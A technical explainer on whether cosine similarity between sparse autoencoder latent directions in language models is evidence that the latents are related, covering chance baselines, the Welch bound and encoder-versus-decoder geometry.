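# Cosine similarity between sparse autoencoder directions as evidence that latents are related

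## What is compared, and four meanings of "related"

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each of its units, or latents, has two vectors. The encoder vector determines which inputs the latent fires on, and the decoder vector is what the latent adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the larger network's activity. Researchers compare latents by the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, and they often take a high cosine as a sign that the latents are related. But "related" can mean several things, and a cosine may be good evidence for one of them and poor evidence for another.

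### Activation vectors and the autoencoder

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and updates that list at each layer. The list at a given point in the model is called an activation vector. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output) has 768 entries.

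*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses about such vectors. One is that the model represents each meaningful property, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. The other, superposition, is that the model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Beyond that number, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature then picks up some of the signal of others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

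A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. For latent $i$, with encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and a constant $b_i$ (its bias), the activation on an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$h_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The latent fires when $h_i$ is above zero. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

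$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i h_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ comes close to $\mathbf{x}$ while few latents fire on any one input. Templeton and colleagues enforce sparsity by penalizing the total activation. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. Anthropic's autoencoders had between 1 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token.

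In a small example, the activation vector has two entries and the model represents three features, one more than can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Three latents capture these features, and all biases and the constant vector are zero.

| Latent | Decoder vector | Encoder vector | Encoder sum for x = (2.6, 0.8) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 |
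| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.56 | 0 |

The reconstruction, 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), is exact. Reconstruction fails when features 1 and 3 occur together at strength one. The activation vector is then (0.2, −0.6), and the latents fire at 0.65, 0 and 0.2 when they should fire at 1, 0 and 1. An autoencoder of this kind works well only if those two features seldom occur on the same token.

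Much of the literature uses "feature" to mean the latent itself. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a latent as a component that the autoencoder has learned, and a feature as a property of the model that one or more latents may capture. This distinction makes it meaningful to ask whether two latents are the same feature.

### The cosine

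For two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of $\mathbf{u}$ doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the result does not depend on length.

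For decoder vectors this is as it should be, because their length carries no information of its own. One can double a latent's decoder vector, halve its activation and get the same reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the standard training recipe removes this freedom by holding every decoder vector at length one. At that length the decoder cosine is simply the dot product, which is how Suvorikova and colleagues define it:

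$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k.$$

The encoder cosine ignores the length of the encoder vector and the bias, which together determine how strong a signal must be before the latent fires. Two latents with an encoder cosine of exactly 1 can therefore fire on different sets of inputs, with the one that has the stricter bias firing on fewer.

In the example, latents 1 and 2 have a decoder cosine of 0.6 but an encoder cosine of −0.6, because the encoder has to tell overlapping directions apart, while the decoder only has to reproduce them. Saying that two latents "have a cosine of 0.6" is therefore incomplete without specifying the encoder or decoder. Most of the literature means the decoder.

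### Four relations between latents

**Similar explanations.** Researchers usually learn what a latent represents by looking at the inputs on which it fires, and for large dictionaries they use a language model to do this. O'Neill and colleagues gave one model the five abstracts of scientific papers on which a latent fired most strongly, along with some on which it did not fire, and asked for a label. To check the label, they had a second model use it alone to predict whether the latent would fire on other abstracts. Two latents can then be compared by converting their labels into vectors with a text-embedding model and taking the cosine similarity of those vectors. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) does this with BGE-large-en-v1.5 and compares each latent's nearest neighbours by explanation with its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine. Both lists use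 cosine similarity, but the explanation list compares descriptions of the latents, not their weights.

**Similar firing.** Two latents may respond to the same inputs, whatever anyone writes about them. Suvorikova and colleagues measure this by multiplying the two activations on each input, averaging the products, and dividing by what the average would be if the two latents always fired in proportion:

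$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}[h_j h_k] \;\Big/\; \Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]} \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}\Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Activations are never negative, so the measure runs from 0, when the latents never fire together, to 1, when one activation is always the same multiple of the other. Some studies instead use the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each latent's mean first and can fall below zero. Both measures depend on the texts used, because a pair that fires together in legal documents may never do so in computer code.

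**Similar causal effect.** A latent's contribution to the activation vector is $h_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$. One can subtract that contribution, let the rest of the model run, and record how the output changes. Write $\Delta_j(\mathbf{x})$ for the change, a list with one number for each output (for instance one for each token the model might produce next). Causal similarity asks whether removing latent $j$ and removing latent $k$ push the outputs the same way on the same inputs:

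$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_k\|^2}}.$$

It has the same form as activation similarity, but uses output changes instead of activations. It can be negative because removing one latent may raise a token's score while removing the other lowers it.

In the toy example, suppose only two inputs occur, equally often: (2.6, 0.8), where latents 1 and 2 fire at 2 and 1, and (1.2, 1.6), where they fire at 0 and 2. Their activation similarity is 2/√20, or about 0.45. If the model's output were the activation vector itself, their causal similarity would be 0.27. If later layers instead routed the two decoder directions to separate outputs, it would be 0, although the decoder cosine is 0.6 in both cases.

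**Duplicates or fragments of one feature.** In the last relation, two latents represent the same feature or parts of it. They may be near-copies in the same dictionary or counterparts in different autoencoders. One feature may also be spread over several latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall an early case of such feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaced a latent for base64 text with three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Absorption divides a feature less evenly. In an example that Paulo and Belrose cite, a latent for words that begin with "L" does not fire on "lion" because a latent for the token "lion" fires instead. Fragments of a feature may each fire on different inputs and never fire together. A pair can therefore have this relation and score zero on activation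 similarity, so testing whether latents fire together cannot replace testing whether they represent the same feature or parts of it.

### Why researchers use the cosine, and for what

Decoder cosine is attractive mainly because it takes little compute. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that one can compute it from the autoencoder's weights alone, without collecting activations or intervening on the model. A dictionary of 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs, and one matrix multiplication gives the cosines of all of them. Activation similarity requires running the model over a large body of text, and causal similarity requires further runs with the latents' contributions removed.

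Bussmann and Leask give the same reason in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an early post on comparing dictionaries. They also report that, for similar latents, the decoder cosine correlated highly with a measure of co-firing. They chose the decoder over the encoder at Neel Nanda's suggestion, because encoder weights partly serve to suppress interference, while the decoder vector determines what the latent does downstream.

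Most people first meet cosine similarity between latents in lists of nearest latents. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a "Top Features by Cosine Similarity" panel on a latent's page. A reader who opens a GPT-2 small latent that a language model has described as "superlatives indicating proximity or similarity" can go from there to its nearest neighbours, and will naturally expect them to be related to it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses neighbours by decoder cosine as hard tests of a latent's explanation, because a precise explanation should separate the contexts where the latent is active from those where its neighbours are. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, average the cosines between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours to measure how crowded its part of the dictionary is.

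Cosine similarity is also used to match latents between two autoencoders, since latents come in no particular order. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the one in the other dictionary that has the highest decoder cosine. O'Neill and colleagues do this to trace how latents split as dictionaries grow. This rule can give many latents the same partner, and Paulo and Belrose prefer the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They run it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By that standard, two autoencoders trained on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents when the autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the one-to-one pairing without a cut-off and reports the mean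 cosine of the matched pairs.

Researchers also use cosine similarity to count duplicates. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that some autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, have between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour has a decoder cosine above 0.97. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in the dictionaries they trained.

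Most of these uses need a cosine threshold for calling two latents similar, and the usual choice is 0.7. Bussmann and Leask called this value somewhat arbitrary, but they supported it with an experiment. They added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, one at a time, and recorded whether the reconstruction got better or worse. Of the 657 latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of 0.7 or less, 628 improved it. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 made it worse, presumably because the smaller dictionary already covered what they added. The value is also close to 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, at which a vector's components parallel and perpendicular to another vector are equal in size. Leask and colleagues kept 0.7 for GPT-2 but used 0.4 for Gemma Scope, on the basis of exploratory analysis. Droste and colleagues report results at both values, and Lim and colleagues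 still use 0.7 to decide whether a latent has reappeared in another training run. These thresholds are conventions, and the experiment behind 0.7 measured reconstruction error rather than any of the four relations.

### The question as one of inference

Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from decoder cosine similarity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) says that it "directly measures semantic redundancy" and is the right measure of whether latents duplicate one another. Droste and colleagues interpret it more narrowly, as measuring whether two latents write in similar directions, not whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other.

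The disagreement is easier to handle as a question about evidence. For a given relation $R$ and an observed cosine $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid c)}{P(\text{not } R \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid R)}{P(c \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds that the pair is related before looking at the cosine. The middle fraction is how many times more common such a cosine is among related pairs than among unrelated ones, and it is all the evidence the cosine provides. Both matter because a large dictionary has so many pairs. Suppose that one pair in 100,000 were fragments of the same feature, and that a cosine above 0.7 were 10,000 times as common among those pairs as among the rest (both figures are invented). A randomly chosen pair above 0.7 would still have odds of only about one to ten of being fragments.

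The middle fraction may differ between explanations, firing, causal effect and identity, and it may also differ between dictionaries. Similarly, a low cosine is evidence against a relation only to the extent that related pairs rarely have low cosines.

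## How large a cosine arises by chance

The strength of a cosine as evidence that two latents are related depends on how often unrelated latents have one as large. The simplest model of unrelated latents treats their decoder vectors as random directions, each equally likely to point anywhere. Under this model, we can calculate that frequency exactly.

### Random directions

The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Since all directions are equally likely, we can rotate the space so that the first vector is (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Its distribution is symmetric around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Because the mean is 0, this average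 is the variance of the cosine, and its square root is the standard deviation.

In a large dictionary the tail matters more than the standard deviation. The points on the sphere whose first coordinate equals $c$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and in many dimensions the surface of that smaller sphere shrinks very fast as $c$ moves away from zero. The density of the cosine is proportional to

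$$(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text search that needed the same baseline, gives the exact tail. For a positive cosine it comes to

$$P(c > t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function, available in any statistics package. Near zero the density is almost a normal curve. The study therefore treats three standard deviations as a threshold for significance, since over 99.7% of random pairs fall within it. That is reasonable for a single pair chosen in advance. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, with its 302 million pairs, about 400,000 random pairs would lie more than three standard deviations above zero.

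At a cosine of 0.2, the formula gives one pair in 90 million, or 3.4 pairs in the whole dictionary. The normal approximation gives 4.5 because it overestimates the probability far out in the tail. At 0.3, the expected number in the whole dictionary is about three billionths of a pair, effectively none.

A latent's nearest neighbour has the largest of 24,575 cosines, so the right comparison is with the largest of 24,575 random cosines. The median of that maximum is 0.145, the value that a single random cosine exceeds with probability of about $\ln 2 / 24{,}575$. If the directions were random, nine out of ten nearest neighbours would have a cosine between 0.132 and 0.165. A common approximation for $N$ latents in $d$ dimensions, $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$, gives 0.162, which is a little high because it drops the factor in front of the exponential in the tail probability.

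*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that, for the largest cosine among all pairs, $c_{\max}$, the quantity $d\,c_{\max}^2$ is close to $4 \ln N - \ln \ln N$ plus a random term, whose distribution the paper also gives. For GPT-2 small, this gives a median largest cosine of about 0.21.

The chance level depends on the model. The table shows the same calculation for a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

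| Random directions | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 2,304 |
| Latents | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Pairs | 302 million | 2.15 billion |
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Typical nearest neighbour | 0.145 | 0.088 |
| Largest cosine of any pair | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Smallest possible worst-case overlap | 0.036 | 0.020 |

A cosine of 0.15 is therefore ordinary for a nearest neighbour in the first case, but larger than any we would expect in the second. The number of latents matters much less than the number of dimensions, because the largest cosine expected by chance depends on the number of latents only through its logarithm.

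### The least overlap a dictionary can have

Random directions are not the most spread out that $N$ vectors can be. The last row of the table is the Welch bound, which limits how well any arrangement can do. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of $N$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, then, in the form that *High-Resolution Radar via Compressed Sensing* (2008) gives,

$$\mu \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}.$$

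*Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012) notes that a set of vectors meets the Welch bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine. For most combinations of $N$ and $d$, no such arrangement is known, so the bound can be well below what is achievable. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINOv2, searched numerically for the arrangement of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions that minimizes the largest absolute cosine between any two. After six hours on a GPU, the largest was 0.066, compared with a Welch bound of 0.036. For the same number of random directions, it would be about 0.22.

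The largest cosine is a poor summary of a dictionary because a single pair of duplicates pushes it to 1. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore prefers a cumulative measure, the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one latent and a group of others.

An averaged form of the Welch bound is more useful here. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, state it for the mean of the squared cosines over all pairs, each vector's pair with itself included: that mean can never be below $1/d$. One can also say exactly what raises it. Let $q_k$ be the share of the decoder vectors' total squared length that lies along the $k$-th principal axis of the dictionary. Then

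$$\text{mean squared cosine} = \sum_k q_k^2.$$

The sum equals $1/d$ when the vectors are spread equally over all $d$ axes, and $1/m$ when they are spread equally over only $m$ of them, so its inverse can be read as an effective number of dimensions. Random directions give a value very close to the minimum, $1/d$. A mean squared cosine well above $1/d$ therefore shows that the dictionary's vectors are concentrated along some directions of the space more than others. It does not show whether any latents are related, or which ones.

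### Trained dictionaries against random ones

The directions in trained dictionaries overlap more than random directions do. An informal comment on an open-source replication of Anthropic's work gave an early measurement for one dictionary, using only the latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000. The cosines between these latents had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002. By the formula above, random directions would have a variance of 0.0005 in that space, which had about 2,000 dimensions, and 0.002 in a space with about 500.

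A second informal comparison used a public dictionary for the residual stream at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It compared a histogram of each latent's highest decoder cosine with any other latent to the same histogram for random directions. The trained latents had clearly closer neighbours. Their 10th and 100th closest neighbours were also closer than those of random directions, which would have cosines of about 0.12 and 0.095 in a set of 24,576. A few scattered duplicates could explain close first neighbours but not close hundredth ones, so the excess similarity must be spread widely through the dictionary.

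The newer *Into the Rabbit Hull* compares its DINOv2 dictionary with both kinds of baseline, random vectors and vectors spread as far apart as possible. Autoencoder training usually starts from decoder vectors that are close to random, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* finds that it moves them further from the most spread-out arrangement. Most pairs still have cosines near zero, but the distribution has heavier tails than the random one, and some latents form tight clusters. Other pairs have cosines near −1, and several of these respond to opposed properties, such as white and black shirts. Under the uniform model a cosine of −0.9 is as improbable as one of 0.9, so a search that sorts neighbours from the highest cosine down will miss pairs that are just as unlikely to arise by chance.

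A dictionary can have less overlap than this and remain useful, so a shortage of dimensions does not force the overlap. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with and without a penalty on squared cosines, then adapted the language model to run with the dictionary in place. Overlap fell steadily as they increased the penalty, while accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems did not drop significantly. Because they also changed the model, the result is only weak evidence of how the original model arranges its features.

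The amount of overlap also depends on what the autoencoder is trained to reproduce. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 small with one trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activation vectors. The mean cosine to the nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher in the ordinary dictionary, a gap larger than the chance level of 0.145. If the second dictionary were at chance, the average latent in the first would have a neighbour at about 0.31. The ordinary dictionary had somewhat more active latents, but this did not account for the difference. When the second dictionary was replaced by one also trained to keep activations in later layers accurate, the gap was only 0.04.

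### Why the uniform model is too easy to beat

All of these comparisons reject the hypothesis that decoder vectors point in uniformly random directions, which hardly anyone believed. The activation vectors that an autoencoder has to reconstruct are far from uniformly distributed, and two latents can point in similar directions because both are fitted to that same uneven distribution.

One source of overlap is a shared mean. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found an average cosine of about 0.42 between pairs of layer 1 activation vectors in GPT-2 small, taken from randomly chosen texts. This was after subtracting the autoencoder's constant vector, which might have been expected to remove what the activations share. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* likewise reports that activations cluster around a dominant mean direction,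 and that encoder vectors are almost perpendicular to it.

Suppose that every decoder vector is a unit vector with the same component of length $a$ along a common direction, and that the rest of each vector is random. The expected cosine between two such vectors is then $a^2$ instead of 0. With $a = 0.5$, the shared component accounts for a quarter of each vector's squared length, and the average pair has a cosine of 0.25. Real decoder vectors may not all share a component, since the common direction could be present only in a handful of latents that fire on nearly every token. In the replication dictionary the mean cosine was 0.0026, so a component common to all latents cannot explain the excess there.

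High-variance directions are a better candidate for that case, because they can widen the distribution of cosines without moving its mean. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives the usual normal approximation for word embeddings by assuming that no single coordinate dominates the dot product. If a few coordinates do dominate, the cosine behaves as it would in a space of only a few dimensions. Suppose, for example, that ten of 768 directions share half of the variance equally and the others share the rest equally. Cosines between random vectors then have a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.036 if all directions had equal variance. About 2% of pairs exceed 0.3, even though the vectors are drawn independently.

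Ordinary training uses a squared-error loss, so mistakes along a high-variance direction increase the loss more, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* suggests that the autoencoder assigns more latents there as a result. This would also fit the difference that Braun and colleagues found, since an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output does not lower its loss by reproducing variance that the model does not use. Neither study isolates the cause, and latents may also be closer together because their features tend to occur together.

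Some of the structure may exist before the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on versions of the Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings these dictionaries scored about as well as dictionaries from trained models on reconstruction and on how well a language model could explain their latents, although the latents tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens. One explanation they consider is that text already has sparse, overlapping structure, which a random network passes on. They compared scores, not angles, but the same dictionaries would make a good baseline for decoder cosines, because any excess that also appears with random weights cannot be evidence about what the model learned.

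### Stricter comparisons

A first improvement is to draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) did this for a different question in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and their results show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction, which made reconstruction errors look pathological. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the activation along the difference between two random vectors that had the activations' mean and covariance. Most of the gap between reconstruction errors and random directions disappeared, though the match varied from layer to layer. All the latent directions affected the output more than uniform directions did, but some affected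 it less than the covariance-matched ones.

To apply this to decoder cosines, one would draw one matched random vector per latent, scale each to length one, and compute the cosine between every pair. Lee and Heimersheim take differences between draws, which cancels the mean and leaves only the effect of unequal variance. Using single draws would include the shared mean. This baseline may be too strict. If many related features lie close together, they will produce a high-variance direction, and a baseline that copies the covariance will count part of their real relation as chance.

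Another option is to remove the common component from the decoder vectors before comparing them: subtract their mean, or delete the few directions along which they vary most, and scale what is left back to length one. If two vectors have a cosine $c$ and share a component of length $a$ that is perpendicular to the rest of both, the new cosine is

$$c' = \frac{c - a^2}{1 - a^2}.$$

This correction lowers middling cosines more than high ones. With $a = 0.5$, a cosine of 0.30 falls to 0.07, while one of 0.90 falls only to 0.87. The number of directions to delete is a judgement call, and a deleted direction may have carried meaning, so a cautious analysis would report the cosine before and after deletion.

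Neither method allows for differences among latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that, in the median dictionary, the quarter of latents contributing most to total activation had 1.64 times the average number of neighbours with a cosine above 0.7. A high cosine is therefore less surprising for some latents than for others. Latents that fire often have more chances to share common directions, so it makes sense to compare each pair with other pairs whose members fire about as often. Giglemiani and colleagues used a similar control when they built artificial activation vectors, replacing each active latent with one of the ten closest to it in firing frequency. The same matching would work for cosines and could be combined with either method.

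### Cosines of 0.3 and of 0

In GPT-2 small, a cosine of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from zero under the uniform model, and a random dictionary would not be expected to contain a single such pair. It can still be very weak evidence that two latents are related. If many unrelated latents share a few strong directions, cosines of 0.3 may be common among them, and the ratio in Bayes' rule will then be close to 1 however small the uniform probability is. Researchers already treat such values as low. Leask and colleagues present one latent as missing from a smaller dictionary, although its nearest counterparts there have cosines of about 0.3 with it and the nearest of 768 random directions would reach only about 0.11. At the usual threshold of 0.7, coincidence is hardly a concern under any of these baselines, but it is still unclear which relation, if any, the similar directions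 reflect.

A cosine near 0 is only weak evidence that two latents are unrelated, because nearly every pair has one. In 768 dimensions, 83% of random pairs fall between −0.05 and 0.05. If, hypothetically, only 40% of related pairs fell in that range, finding a pair there would roughly halve the odds that it is related, which matters little if those odds were already tiny.

Related latents can have cosines near zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) selected the latents that best detect words beginning with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter, which gave 22 distinct latents in each of two dictionaries. These latents all concern the spelling of the same small group of words, but their median pairwise cosine was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs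 perfectly even when two of its latents always fire in proportion and have a decoder cosine of exactly 0. This could happen if a model's activations always contained two perpendicular components in the same ratio and each latent reconstructed one of them.

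## Why encoder and decoder vectors have different geometry

Encoder and decoder vectors serve different purposes, so two latents can fire in perfect proportion and still have perpendicular decoder vectors. A decoder vector approximates the direction in which a feature moves the model's activation vector. An encoder vector is used to estimate the strength of that feature from an activation vector that also contains other features. One vector could serve both purposes if all features were at right angles, but when features overlap, the best vector for detecting a feature usually differs from the feature's own direction.

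### The ideal linear detector

Suppose the activation vector is a sum of features, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. We can measure each strength from its mean, since a bias can absorb the means. The best linear detector for feature $i$ is the vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ that minimizes the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} - z_i)^2]$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

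$$C\,\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i\,\mathbf{x}], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top],$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors. If the strengths are uncorrelated, only feature $i$'s own term survives on the right-hand side, which becomes $\sigma_i^2\,\mathbf{d}_i$, with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of $z_i$. Therefore

$$\mathbf{w}_i = \sigma_i^2\, C^{-1} \mathbf{d}_i.$$

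The inverse covariance shrinks the components of $\mathbf{d}_i$ along directions in which activation vectors vary a lot, since a signal there probably comes from other features. It enlarges the components along directions with little variation.

Take two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and let both strengths have variance 1. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix},$$

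and the ideal encoder vectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the same as those of latents 1 and 2 in the first section's example. Each is perpendicular to the other latent's decoder vector, so neither latent picks up any of the other's signal. Both have length 1.25 and their dot product is −0.9375, which makes their cosine −0.6. Each has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector, and so a cosine of 0.8 with it.

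For any decoder cosine $c$, the same calculation gives an encoder cosine of $-c$ and a cosine of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors. At a decoder cosine of 0.9, these are −0.9 and 0.44. In this ideal case, the encoder vectors become more opposed as the decoder vectors become more similar.

With more than two latents, exact detection is still possible if no decoder vector is a linear combination of the others. The cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is then $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the decoder vector's squared length that the other latents' decoder vectors can reproduce. If a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, its decoder vectors cannot all be linearly independent, and the formula with $C^{-1}$ gives a compromise that suppresses the interference contributing the most variance.

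### Where the ideal breaks down

The result of $-c$ depends on the two latents being the only source of variation. In a real dictionary thousands of other features contribute too, and a latent that fires on one token in a thousand adds very little variance of its own. We can represent the other features as background noise, equal in every direction, with $r$ times the variance of either latent's strength. For a decoder cosine of 0.6, the formula gives:

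| Background variance, r | Cosine between the two encoder vectors | Cosine between a latent's own two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

As the background grows, rejecting one particular neighbour matters less, and each encoder vector turns towards its own decoder vector. The encoder cosine changes sign at $r = \sqrt{1-c^2}$ and eventually approaches the decoder cosine.

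Real background variance is uneven, which changes the last column. Suppose two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.7, and each has a component of length 0.7 along the same direction of very high variance. The ideal encoders drop that component. The cosine between the encoders is then (0.7 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.41, and each encoder has a cosine of about 0.71 with its own decoder vector. Encoder vectors can therefore differ substantially from their decoder vectors and still have positive cosines with one another.

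The derivation also leaves out the threshold. Suppose the two features with a decoder cosine of 0.6 never occur together and always have strength one when present. Each encoder vector can then be 2.5 times its decoder vector, with a bias of −1.5. Feature 1 alone gives latent 1 an activation of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and latent 2 an activation of 2.5 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0, both of which are correct. The encoder cosine is now 0.6 instead of −0.6, although the decoder vectors are the same. If both features do occur together, each latent fires at 2.5 when it should fire at 1, so this solution suits only latents that rarely fire together, and it also fails when a feature's strength varies.

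Keeping only the $k$ largest activations removes even that restriction on strength. With $k = 1$, no biases and encoder vectors equal to the decoder vectors, feature 1 at strength $s$ gives scores of $s$ and $0.6s$. The autoencoder keeps only the larger score and reconstructs the input exactly, so the second latent's nonzero score causes no error.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) separates these mechanisms. It starts from an autoencoder with no biases, whose encoder vectors equal its unit-length decoder vectors. It then allows biases, longer encoder vectors and independent encoder directions, one at a time, to find out what each contributes.

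The same work also distinguishes two kinds of interference. Decoder interference is the decoder cosine times the average product of the two activations, so it is zero for latents that never fire together, whatever their cosine. The other kind is the dot product of one latent's encoder vector with another's decoder vector, and it depends on which latent supplies the encoder vector. In the first section's example, the dot product is −0.8 for latent 3's encoder vector and latent 1's decoder vector, but −0.35 for latent 1's encoder vector and latent 3's decoder vector. A cosine between two latents cannot show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

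### Measured angles between a latent's two vectors

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, let the encoder and decoder vectors differ, and they did differ after training. Latents with closely related decoder vectors had encoder weights offset in a way that prevented confusion between them. An informal replication the same year found a median cosine of 0.5 between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, excluding latents that almost never fired. The cosines seemed to form two clusters, around 0.5 and 0.75. Random directions in the 2,048-dimensional space would typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the two vectors were clearly related but far from equal.

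Later measurements are similar or somewhat higher. O'Neill and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.57 in a dictionary for embeddings of scientific abstracts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports median angles of 24 to 50 degrees (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64) across several families of autoencoders. These dictionaries differ in model, size and training method, so the spread has no single obvious cause.

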